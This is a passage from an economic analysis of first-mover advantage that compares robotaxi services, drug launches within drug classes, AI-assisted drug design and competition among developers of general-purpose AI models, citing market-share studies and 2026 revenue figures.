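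Infobae relays press reports that Waymo objected to how its cars were cleaned and routed, while Uber objected that the cars went out of service in bad weather and called the financial terms unsustainable. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave a different reason, which was that passengers who ask for a driverless car on Uber may get a human driver if no Waymo is nearby. Uber says it offered to add a separate robotaxi option and that Waymo declined, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

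Mawakana also said that Waymo had used partners early on "because we didn't have the scale". That fits Teece's account of who collects the profit. A company without customers has to share its fares with one that has them, until it no longer needs to. If an app took 20 percent of the fares in the example above, the profit per car would fall from $39,700 to $17,600, which gives Waymo a strong reason to find its own passengers. Investors seem to have believed it could, since Uber's shares fell by more than 4 percent on the day the plan became public.

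Uber could still gain the stronger bargaining position if it found enough other suppliers. It could then make them bid for its passengers, which it cannot do while one supplier is far ahead of the rest. Uber plans to have 700 robotaxis on its app by the end of 2026 and 2,000 by the end of 2027, and it has promised to buy vehicles from partners such as Nuro and Rivian once their systems prove safe without a driver. In Nashville, passengers can order a Waymo through either Waymo's app or Lyft's, so neither company controls access to the other's customers.

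### One or two winners, or many

Those who expect one or two winners believe the advantages above reinforce each other. More rides would bring more data and denser fleets, which would bring more rides, and high development costs would discourage other companies. Waymo's investors take this view and expect Waymo to win, while Musk expects Tesla to. He told analysts in April 2025 that Tesla might end up with 99 percent of the market, and he described the week Tesla passed Waymo in Austin as no contest. Tesla's net profit fell by 43 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and much of what its shareholders hope for depends on robotaxis.

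Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, argues that many companies will succeed in autonomous driving. Uber needs many suppliers if it is to be the marketplace where they look for passengers, because a single supplier could do without it. Lyft is in the same position, and its finance chief, Michael Brous, told Reuters that robotaxis would take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale. That forecast also suits a company that earns most of its money from rides with human drivers, but he had practical reasons for it, including hardware, regulation and public hostility to AI.

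The number of companies still entering supports the second view. Mobileye, which spent years supplying driving technology to carmakers, plans to start its own robotaxi service in 2027 (InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026)). Three companies run sizeable fleets in China, although Chinese officials decide who may operate and could have chosen otherwise. But Uber, Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors all spent heavily and then abandoned their own programmes or the companies they had backed, so many entrants may not survive long enough to profit.

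A market could also have many companies nationally and one strong leader in each city. This seems the most likely outcome if fleet density is the main advantage, because a large fleet in Phoenix doesn't help a passenger in Dallas. Companies would then have a reason to hurry into each new city, even though none could win the whole country by being first.

### What would settle the question

Austin should provide the earliest good evidence of whether being first is profitable, because Waymo and Tesla both already sell driverless rides there. If Waymo keeps most of the rides at about its present fares after Tesla offers a comparable service, it has an advantage that a follower cannot easily remove. If fares fall close to the cost of running a car, being first will have earned Waymo little in Austin, whatever its share of rides.

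The end of Waymo's arrangement with Uber will show how much Uber's app is worth to Waymo. If Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta are as busy in late 2028 as they were before, Waymo did not need Uber's customers. If the cars are empty more often, or Waymo returns to Uber on terms worse for Waymo, Uber is in the stronger position to take the profit.

Waymo has charged for rides in Phoenix since 2018, longer than in any other city, so most of the costs of entering that market are behind it. A published profit for Phoenix alone would be better evidence that the business can make money than expansion into any number of new cities. A continuing loss there would be hard to attribute to expansion. Alphabet does not publish accounts for individual cities.

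Another useful measure would be how long the next follower takes to go from its first driverless ride to a service that covers a whole city, including freeways and the airport. If that time keeps shrinking, rivals are learning from Waymo's work faster than Waymo is adding to its lead. Because Waymo is also unusually well funded, the most informative comparison would be between cities it entered first and similar cities that a rival entered first. So far, San Francisco is the only large American city in the second group.

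## Who profits from being first in drug development

Only a few cities have competing robotaxi services, but drug companies have competed in more than a hundred drug classes, which are groups of drugs that work by the same biological mechanism. The first drug in a class usually gets more than an equal share of the class's sales. But the extra share is often small, and a better drug can take the lead years later.

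### What a patent protects

A drug's most valuable patent usually covers its molecule and often a family of close relatives. The company may also hold patents on how the drug is made, the device that injects it or its use in treating particular diseases. A rival can still usually sell a structurally different molecule that acts on the same target.

Companies have tried to patent the mechanism itself, but American courts have usually stopped them. Amgen claimed every antibody that blocks PCSK9, a protein that keeps cholesterol in the blood, by attaching to a certain part of it. Its patents described 26 such antibodies, but the claim could have covered millions. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the claim was invalid because Amgen had not taught others how to make everything it claimed. Sanofi and its partner Regeneron could go on selling their own antibody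 for the same target.

A follower with a new molecule has to run its own trials, because the new molecule may fail or cause harm where the first did not. But the follower already knows from the first drug that the target works. If acting on a target has a one in five chance of helping patients, and half the molecules tested against a good target succeed, a company that goes first has a 10 percent chance of success and one that waits for proof has a 50 percent chance. If each attempt costs $100 million, a successful drug costs $1 billion on average for companies that go first and $200 million for those that wait.

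Many companies don't wait for a competitor's drug to be approved before developing their own. *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling* (Yan, 2018) cites research by DiMasi and Paquette showing that in about 90 percent of drug classes, a second drug had already reached phase 3 when the first won approval. The makers of those second drugs had been racing to be first and lost. Companies still crowd into the same targets. The investment firm a16z reports that 68 percent of the targets pursued by the ten largest drug companies have at least five competing drugs.

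### How large the advantage is

*Pharma's first-to-market advantage* (Cha and Yu, 2014), written for the consulting firm McKinsey, examined 492 drug launches in 131 classes between 1986 and 2012. Ten years after the first launch in a class, the first drug's share of sales was on average six percentage points above an equal share, which in a class of four would mean 31 percent instead of 25. The first drug led its class less than half the time, and drugs that launched fifth did not do much worse than those that launched second.

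Cha and Yu left out drugs with annual sales below $100 million, so survivor bias makes being first look better than it was. They also left out drugs that never faced a competitor while under patent, which makes being first look worse.

Yan, then an economics student at Emory University, found a larger gap among 213 branded drugs in 97 American markets between 1997 and 2011. Over the first five years, first movers' market share was about 23 percentage points higher than followers', after adjusting for price, promotion and side effects. In a class of two drugs, that gap would mean a split of about 62 to 38, compared with 56 to 44 if the first mover had six points more than its fair share. The two studies may differ partly because Yan looked at the early years, when many followers had just entered the market.

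These estimates can stand in for the first mover's share, which the models of racing do not specify. In the examples based on Choi and colleagues' model, firms waited when that share was 60 percent and raced when it was 80 percent. The average drug class appears to be much closer to 60 percent.

### How long the lead has to be

In Cha and Yu's data, a lead of a year or less brought no advantage, while a lead of three years or more brought a sizeable one. In Yan's sample, drugs that entered within two years of the first had no statistically significant disadvantage, but those that entered later had a market share 32 points below the first mover's. Only 21 drugs in Yan's sample entered within two years, so the study could have missed a moderate disadvantage.

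The likely reason is that doctors and patients settle on a drug. Yan found that the average market reached about 80 percent of its eventual size within two years of the first launch. After that, a new drug has to win over patients who already take another one. In Medical Xpress' *New research predicts market share for drug makers* (2015), David Ridley of Duke University asked why patients would switch to a drug "that's basically the same."

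To separate timing from quality, Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, studied 50 later entrants that American and French regulators generally considered little or no better than existing drugs. They estimated the highest share that a second drug reached in its first four years as

23 + (0.46 × its percentage of promotional spending) − (0.9 × quarters of delay) − 6 if a third drug follows.

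The second drug's market share peaks at 34 percent if it arrives two years after the first, has 53 percent of the promotional spending and has a third drug following it. If it arrives after six months instead, its share peaks at about 40 percent, so the extra 18 months lower the peak by between five and six points. Even 34 percent is about a fair share in a class of three, so a company can be two years behind and still have a substantial product.

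Régnier and Ridley also calculated that launching four months sooner with a priority review voucher raises a second drug's peak market share by 1.2 points, or $12 million in the peak year for a $1 billion drug. Yet Medical Xpress reported that one voucher sold for $350 million in August 2015. The buyer must have expected most of its return from selling sooner, or planned to use the voucher on a much bigger drug.

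L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late?* (2025) compared the American sales of 189 later entrants that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2023. The 28 that arrived within two years of the first drug averaged about $1,120 million in their fifth year, compared with about $380 million for the other 161. Some of these sales are forecasts. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of delay if companies move fastest on diseases with many patients, because fast followers would then have higher sales whatever their timing. Studies of market share largely avoid this problem because they compare drugs within a class.

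### When a better drug overtakes the first

Schulze and Ringel reported in *What Matters Most in Biopharma Commercial Success?* that being the best drug in a class was once worth as much as being the first, but that this had become less true. Their 2013 study for Boston Consulting Group covered 53 drugs in 15 classes, according to Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success*. A drug that was second but better earned 12 percent less than one that was both first and better. A drug with a strong medical advantage earned 38 percent of the best-case value if it arrived two to five years after the first, and 17 percent if it arrived more than five years after.

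Reuters Events gives two incompatible figures for a first drug of average quality, a loss of 8 percent and a loss of 60 percent, so its account cannot establish how much being first makes up for average quality. The study also grouped 53 drugs by both timing and quality, so some of its figures must be based on only a few drugs.

L.E.K. Consulting's *First vs. Best in Class* (2024) argues that averages may hide two very different outcomes. When later drugs are similar, the first often keeps more than 60 percent of the market. Among cancer drugs, Lynparza had 74 percent in a class of four, and Ibrance had 67 percent in a class of three. But when a later drug is clearly better, it can take most of the market. Eliquis, a blood thinner with a better safety record than Xarelto, took 70 percent of the market even though Xarelto had entered about 18 months earlier. L.E.K. chose these cases to illustrate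 its argument, so they don't show how common each outcome is.

In a 2025 study, only 22 of 189 later entrants sold clearly more than their order of entry would predict, and most of those 22 were more effective or safer than the first drug. A follower therefore needs a medical improvement to overcome a long delay. A company that rushes a mediocre molecule into trials may reach the market first but later be outsold by a competitor.

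### Which companies keep the advantage

In Cha and Yu's study, large drug companies that moved first had an advantage of more than ten points, while other first movers ended up below their fair share. First movers with experience of the disease had almost twice the advantage of those without it. First movers that won approval for additional uses faster than the second entrant did best, at 13 points above fair share.

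Company size also helps later entrants. In L.E.K.'s 2025 study, 18 of the 22 outperforming drugs belonged to companies worth more than $40 billion. Small companies sold more than 40 of the later entrants, and none of those drugs outperformed.

Teece's account of complementary assets would predict this. A large company already has people who visit doctors, negotiate with insurers and run trials for new uses, while a small one has to build or hire those teams. A small company that invents a drug can still profit by selling it to a large one before launch. The buyer's sales then count as a large company's success in these studies, although some of the profit went to the inventor in the purchase price.

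The first mover may also have to persuade health systems to pay for an unfamiliar treatment. *First to Launch, First to Falter?* (Civitelli, Politopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared agencies' decisions on 224 uses of drugs in England, Scotland, Canada and Australia. First-in-class drugs added an average of 2.9 years of healthy life per patient, more than twice as much as later drugs. Yet the agencies rejected 22 percent of them, compared with 12 percent of later drugs that improved on the class and 18 percent of those that merely added to it. These preliminary results suggest that agencies do not favour drugs for being first when deciding what to pay for.

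### From sales to profit

Nearly all these studies measure sales. Yan also made a rough estimate of profit by subtracting promotion, manufacturing and research costs. Drugs that entered more than two years after the first earned about 45 percent less profit, while those that entered sooner did about as well as the first. But Yan had no data on research costs for individual drugs and assumed that they were half of promotional spending. The first mover's advantage over slow followers disappeared if it had spent about five times as much on research as they had. In the invented example above, companies that went first spent five times as much per successful drug.

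Generic drugs are useful for studying profit because the competing products are nearly identical. *Pioneering advantage in generic drug competition* examined 49 molecules whose brand-name versions lost exclusivity between 1992 and 2000. The first generic had substantially higher market share and profit than the second and third.

The first biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs made in living cells, won a large share of the market but faced falling prices once a competitor arrived. Car, Vulto and colleagues (2023), in *Biosimilar competition in European markets of TNF-alpha inhibitors*, studied copies of three drugs for arthritis and similar diseases. The first copies captured at least twice as much of the market as the second. When the second arrived, however, the average price of infliximab fell by 26 percent and that of adalimumab by 27 percent. The maker of the first copy can therefore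 keep most of its customers and still lose much of its profit on each dose.

### Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly

The Danish company Novo Nordisk was well ahead in modern obesity drugs, but the American company Eli Lilly overtook it. Both companies' drugs imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite.

| FDA approval | Drug | Seller | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2005 | Byetta | Amylin and Lilly | Diabetes, twice-daily injection |
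| January 2010 | Victoza | Novo | Diabetes, daily injection |
| December 2014 | Saxenda | Novo | Obesity, daily injection |
| December 2017 | Ozempic | Novo | Diabetes, weekly injection |
| June 2021 | Wegovy | Novo | Obesity, weekly injection |
| May 2022 | Mounjaro | Lilly | Diabetes, weekly injection |
| November 2023 | Zepbound | Lilly | Obesity, weekly injection |
| December 2025 | Wegovy pill | Novo | Obesity, daily pill |
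| April 2026 | Foundayo | Lilly | Obesity, daily pill |

Lilly helped sell the first GLP-1 drug, which was for diabetes. In obesity, Novo was first, nearly nine years ahead of Lilly, or 29 months ahead counting only weekly injections. Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound both contain tirzepatide, which also imitates a second hormone, so Lilly could call it the first drug of a new class. But the two companies compete for the same patients, and by either count Lilly entered the obesity market after the two-year window in which followers usually do well.

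Lilly had a more effective drug. In a trial Lilly funded, patients lost an average of 20.2 percent of their weight over 72 weeks on tirzepatide and 13.7 percent on semaglutide, the molecule in Wegovy. Novo had also failed to make enough Wegovy while it was the only company selling a weekly weight-loss injection. Manufacturing problems at a contractor delayed supplies soon after the launch, and shortages lasted for years. Lilly had shortages too, but Novo had already lost its best chance to win patients before a rival arrived.

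Lilly was far ahead of Novo Nordisk by the third quarter of 2026. The figures below come from Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026), Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*, Realtid's *Novo slår förväntningarna* (2026) and *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026). The dollar values for Novo are approximate.

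| Third quarter of 2026 | Lilly | Novo |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $24.4 billion | 79.2 billion kroner ($12 billion) |
| Main diabetes injection | Mounjaro, $10.7 billion | Ozempic, 29.7 billion kroner ($4.6 billion) |
| Obesity pill | Foundayo, $184 million | Wegovy pill, 5.4 billion kroner ($0.8 billion) |
| Net profit | $6.5 billion, up 16 percent | 16.7 billion kroner ($2.6 billion), down 16 percent |

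Lilly's three tirzepatide and pill brands together had sales of $16.3 billion, more than Novo's total sales, a comparison also made in AktienCheck's *Eli Lilly gegen Novo Nordisk* (2026). Excluding one-off charges, which reduced both companies' profits, operating profit was 40 percent of sales at Novo and about 54 percent at Lilly. These profit figures include each company's other drugs, but they suggest that Lilly, the follower, now leads in profit as well as sales.

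Novo still earned a great deal before Lilly caught up. Its annual net profit rose from 48 billion kroner in 2021 to 101 billion in 2024, largely because of semaglutide. Novo's early entry was not a mistake just because Lilly overtook it, since Lilly might have reached the market first if Novo had waited for a better molecule.

Competition is also reducing what the leader earns from each patient. Lilly's sales volume rose 53 percent from a year earlier, but its prices fell 15 percent. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, now offers the drugs to patients for $50 a month. Bernstein analysts estimated that Lilly had won about 70 percent of the 700,000 Medicare patients who had recently started treatment, according to TradingPedia's *Lilly Lifts Sales Outlook on GLP-1 Demand, Trims EPS* (2026).

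### Drugs designed with AI

Companies that use AI to design drugs hope to be first with drugs that work in new ways, but few of their drugs have reached late trials. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1 had succeeded, which is better than the industry's usual rate. Four of the ten that had finished phase 2 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate. If this pattern holds, AI is better at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties than at choosing targets that lead to effective treatments.

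Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI both suggested the target and designed the molecule. It blocks the protein TNIK to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, published in June 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug slows the disease for long.

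Recursion uses AI to analyze images of cells and find new uses for molecules. Its drug REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, seemed safe in a phase 2 trial of 62 patients, and early scans looked promising. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit. Another drug, REC-4881, reduced the number and size of bowel polyps by a median of 43 percent in a small trial without a placebo group. Both drugs were existing molecules, so the trials test Recursion's ability to match a molecule to a disease rather than to design a new one.

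Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet owns, had published no results from trials in people by early 2026. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected its first trials to begin by the end of 2025 but moved the date to the end of 2026. In January 2024, Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic a total of $82.5 million up front to design molecules, and much more if the drugs succeed.

Software can help followers at least as much as first movers. The start-up Nimbus designed the psoriasis drug zasocitinib with software from Schrödinger that combines physics calculations with machine learning. Zasocitinib was second in its class because it blocks TYK2, a protein that Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu already targeted. In December 2022, three months after the FDA approved Sotyktu, Takeda agreed to buy zasocitinib from Nimbus for $4 billion up front, before any doses had been sold. Takeda reported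 successful phase 3 trials three years later.

### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

The software itself is easy to imitate. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. At first, scientists could use it only through a website that limited daily use and barred commercial work. DeepMind released the code that November but still barred commercial use.

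Competitors built models similar to AlphaFold 3 within a few months. Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024 and reported that it placed small molecules correctly in 77 percent of a standard set of tests, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. In November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which companies may use freely. Baidu and ByteDance also produced their own versions. By June 2025, the Boltz team had added a prediction of how strongly a molecule binds to its target, which AlphaFold 3 does not provide.

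DeepMind had described its method in a scientific paper, and the main training data were public, so a rival needed skilled engineers and computing power but did not have to rediscover the method. The data were protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, sometimes in races that the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have studied.

Isomorphic has since become more secretive. In February 2026 it reported test results for a new drug design system but did not release the system or fully explain how it works. Secrecy could give the new system a longer lead than AlphaFold 3 had, but a lead in software is worth money only if it produces better drugs or produces them sooner.

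### Whether AI shortens the lead

AI could shorten the first mover's lead by helping rivals find another molecule for the same target. Clinical trials help preserve that lead, because a rival that enters them later will usually finish later. How much each effect matters depends on when the rival decides to follow.

In this invented example, discovery takes four years without AI and one year with it, and trials and approval take eight years either way. The rival chooses the same target either when the first drug enters trials or three years later, when phase 2 results show that the target works.

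| When the rival starts | Lead without AI | Lead with AI |
|---|---|---|
| When the first drug enters trials | 4 years | 1 year |
| When phase 2 results appear | 7 years | 4 years |

The first mover's lead equals the time a rival waits plus the time the rival needs for discovery. The length of the trials doesn't affect it because both companies have to complete them. If the rival follows at once, AI cuts the lead to a year, which was worth nothing in Cha and Yu's data. If the rival waits for proof, the first mover still has a four-year lead, which is enough for a sizeable advantage.

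Cheaper discovery should encourage more companies to follow the first one immediately, since they would lose less if the target failed. But trials cost far more than designing a molecule, and companies would still have to decide whether to pay for them before knowing that the target works. Many may design a molecule immediately but wait for the first company's phase 2 results before starting trials, which would give the first company a lead of about three years.

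A company with a short lead can also lose it during trials. If the length of each company's trials varies independently with a standard deviation of one year, a rival that starts a year behind will finish first about one time in four. A rival that starts four years behind will almost never finish first. As AI shortens the gaps between rivals, recruiting patients quickly and choosing the right dose will matter more than discovering drugs quickly, and large companies have most of the experience in both recruitment and dosing.

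AI could instead lengthen the lead by finding targets that nobody else would have considered. A company can keep such a target secret until its patent application becomes public, usually 18 months after filing. But once the first trials succeed, every rival knows about the target and has similar tools for designing another molecule.

AI seems more likely to shorten the first mover's lead than to lengthen it. That would make being first with an ordinary drug less valuable and having the best drug more valuable. A shorter lead may not slow the race, however, because companies only a few months apart have more reason to compete over those months.

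### What would settle the question

The obesity pills are a good test of whether a short lead matters. Both companies are large, and Novo's pill had a lead of only a few months, but in the third quarter it sold more than four times as much as Lilly's. Cha and Yu's results imply that this advantage should disappear. If Novo still leads by a wide margin in 2030, a short lead was worth more than their data suggest, unless its pill turns out to be better. The companies' separate trials suggest that Novo's pill may cause slightly more weight loss, but patients must take it on an empty stomach, while they can take Lilly's at any time.

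Researchers could measure the effect of AI by comparing how long the second drug takes to follow the first in classes that began before and after AI tools became common. That interval was shrinking long before modern AI. Yan cites a fall from 5.5 years in the 1980s to 2.8 years in the early 1990s. A faster fall among targets where rivals used AI would be evidence that it helps followers. Because trials take so long, the first useful figures may not arrive until the 2030s.

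Evidence on profit will be harder to get. Researchers would need each drug's research costs, including failed attempts, and its price after the confidential discounts that companies give insurers. Drug companies have these figures for their own products but rarely publish them. With them, researchers could compare the returns of first movers and followers on their investments.

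## Whether the first-mover argument holds for general-purpose AI models

Most writing on AI races is about companies that develop general-purpose models. OpenAI has the best claim to be the first mover. It began charging for access to GPT-3 in 2020, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and began selling subscriptions to it in February 2023. Its closest rival is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. By late 2026 ChatGPT still had a very large audience, but Anthropic's Claude models were about as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic had higher revenue.

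### Who has the best model

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the top place, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

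The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But Epoch counted models, not companies, and a company's new model often takes the lead from its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and o1 led for the next 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI also led from December 11, 2025 until the data ended in June 2026.

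Epoch also counted any improvement in score as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error. According to the scores it published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had led for two weeks that winter. When Epoch recalculated the index in July, the model's score dropped by 1.5 points, and under the revised scores it had never led. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The July scores put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

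The leading developers have often been too close to rank with confidence, though an average over many tests can hide a clear lead in one kind of work, such as programming. They were still close in November 2026, when the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174 on Epoch's index, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On a different index, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

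### How far behind the open models are

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the models. These open-weight models are fast followers that cost users little. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, or 8 points on the index. An earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

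For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If an open model counts as having caught up only when it scores strictly higher than a closed one, the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests, and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. Epoch's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning.

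In Cha and Yu's study of drug launches, a lead of a year or less brought no advantage. A lead of four to seven months might be even less useful in AI, because a business can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, while a patient who switches drugs takes a medical risk. But the AI market grows so quickly that a developer can gain many customers in a few months. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $47 billion between late 2025 and May 2026.

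Anthropic's customers may switch to open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the programming and other tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's revenue kept rising over the next two months, so new business more than replaced any it lost to open models.

### Who has the users

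ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and more than 900 million weekly users by April 2026, according to 余 in *AI產業版圖洗牌？*. Its rivals mostly publish monthly figures. Google reported more than 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app in October 2025, and Meta claimed one billion for its assistant in May 2025. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but usually not as a weekly one, so ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than these numbers suggest.

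The best evidence for a first-mover advantage in general-purpose AI is that ChatGPT kept a huge audience through more than two years when OpenAI often did not have the best model. Habit and a familiar name therefore seem to matter. A follower can get around that advantage, as Meta did by putting its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, which billions of people already used.

Most people use these products free, so a large audience brings in less money than its size suggests. In April 2026 OpenAI had revenue of about $2 billion a month, including sales to businesses, or roughly $27 a year for each weekly user. Anthropic had more than 1,000 business customers each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February.

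### Who has the revenue

Both companies describe their revenue as a run rate, which scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year. The figures in the table come from You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), 余, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate* and *Anthropic's Revenue Reportedly Soars Past $65B, Surpassing OpenAI's $40B*, BusinessToday's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

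| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Early April 2026 | About $24 billion | More than $30 billion |
| End of July to mid-August 2026 | More than $40 billion | More than $65 billion |
| September 2026 | About $50 billion | No figure |
| October 31, 2026 | No figure | About $81 billion |

Nobody has audited these run rates, and the two companies calculate them differently. The differences have already misled investors. In late September, press reports put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion, but it was actually about $50 billion. According to BusinessToday, investors had taken $40 billion as the August figure and added the 70 percent growth that OpenAI reported to them. Parekh wrote in late November that OpenAI was heading for about $70 billion.

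A growing company's run rate is also well above the revenue it has already earned. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Four such quarters would total $67 billion, $14 billion less than the run rate Anthropic reported a month later.

Even so, Anthropic's lead looks real. If OpenAI's run rate was between $50 billion and $70 billion in the autumn, differences in method would have to account for between $11 billion and $31 billion of Anthropic's figure to reverse the order. OpenAI, the first mover, had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025. It lost that lead within a few months, much as Novo Nordisk lost its lead in obesity drugs to Eli Lilly.

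A defender of the first-mover argument could reply that Anthropic won by being first in a different market. Much of its revenue comes from programming, and in February 2025 it released Claude Code, an early example of software that carries out whole programming tasks instead of suggesting the next line. But GitHub had been selling a programming assistant built on an OpenAI model since 2022. Whether Anthropic was a first mover or a follower depends on how narrowly one defines the product, and researchers disagreed about Xerox for the same reason.

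### Who keeps the profit

Anthropic reported an 11 percent operating margin for the third quarter, its second quarterly profit in a row. Both profits are "adjusted" figures that leave out some costs. BusinessToday reported that a leaked prospectus showed a net loss of $42 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025. Two adjusted quarters are thin evidence that the leader in sales will earn a lasting profit. Anthropic also warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

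Developers face pressure to lower their prices. OpenAI charges 20 percent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Meta has released a model that costs $0.10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input, against $8 for Astra. Customers receive part of the benefit when a developer cuts its price, but the cut doesn't prove that margins are shrinking, because the cost of running a model of a given quality also falls.

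Teece's theory is that when others can copy an invention, the owners of complementary assets often profit from it. This suggests looking at the developers' suppliers as well. *Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 chapter by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj for the National Bureau of Economic Research, applies the theory to generative AI.

Azoulay and colleagues first considered what rivals can copy. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Universities teach the underlying mathematics, and patents protect little, partly because courts may treat much AI research as an abstract idea. A developer can still keep its weights, its choice of training data and its methods of refining a model secret. Training also takes craft knowledge, such as a feel for which settings will work, that engineers learn mostly from experience. Azoulay and colleagues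 thought these secrets gave leading firms real protection for the time being, but did not expect that protection to last, because engineers change jobs and secrets leak.

The leak of Meta's Llama model provided a natural experiment. In early 2023 Meta offered Llama only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Within a month other developers had built several improved versions. By the end of the year, 30 percent of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet people kept adopting the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so competitors needed more than good weights.

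Azoulay and colleagues named six complementary assets that could make up the rest.

| Asset | How it could protect the firms that hold it |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Meta's planned stock of 350,000 chips in 2024 would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices |
| Capacity to run the model for customers | Serving ChatGPT may have cost more each week than training GPT-4 had cost in total |
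| Safety and governance | Strict rules would favour firms that already have the staff and procedures |
| Tests of performance | Firms that help to design the tests can influence what counts as good |
| Private training data | If courts require licences, only rich firms may be able to pay |
| Feedback from users | More users could improve the model, which would attract more users |

They predicted that a few firms would control these assets and dominate the market, while start-ups built applications on top. They were less sure about feedback from users, the asset that would give first movers the most direct advantage. They also allowed that cheaper training methods could reduce the value of owning computing power, and that the decisive asset might not have appeared yet.

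The market for general-purpose AI models in 2026 is concentrated, as Azoulay and colleagues predicted, but two of its leaders are young companies that rent or buy much of their computing power from older ones. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models was a single "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta. Several Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, now fill that role.

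Anthropic took in $1.70 of revenue in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on computing. EconoTimes reported that it had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. Anthropic will owe this money even if a rival overtakes it. The payments due by the end of 2030 average about $108 billion a year, more than its present run rate. To keep the same ratio of revenue to computing costs, it would need about $184 billion a year in revenue.

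Suppliers of chips and data centres are in a safer position than developers because they can sell to whichever developer is ahead. Amazon and Alphabet also own shares in Anthropic, so they can profit from its success both as suppliers and as shareholders. A race to build the best model could therefore enrich suppliers more reliably than the winning developer.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The strongest objection to all this evidence is that it comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems begin to do it, a laboratory with a better model could improve its next model faster, and that model would speed up the research after it. A lead of a few weeks, worth little today, could then become too large for anyone to close. Choi and colleagues mention this effect among their reasons to expect a first-mover advantage in AI.

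Whether the lead grows depends on how one measures it. If two laboratories follow the same path and one is some time behind, then

lead in capability = speed of progress × lead in time.

Open models have recently lagged by four months, or about 8 points on Epoch's index. If AI made research ten times faster at every laboratory that reached a certain level, a follower would reach that level four months late and stay four months behind. But four months of progress would then equal about 80 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The follower's product would look badly out of date, even though it would match the leader's current model in four months.

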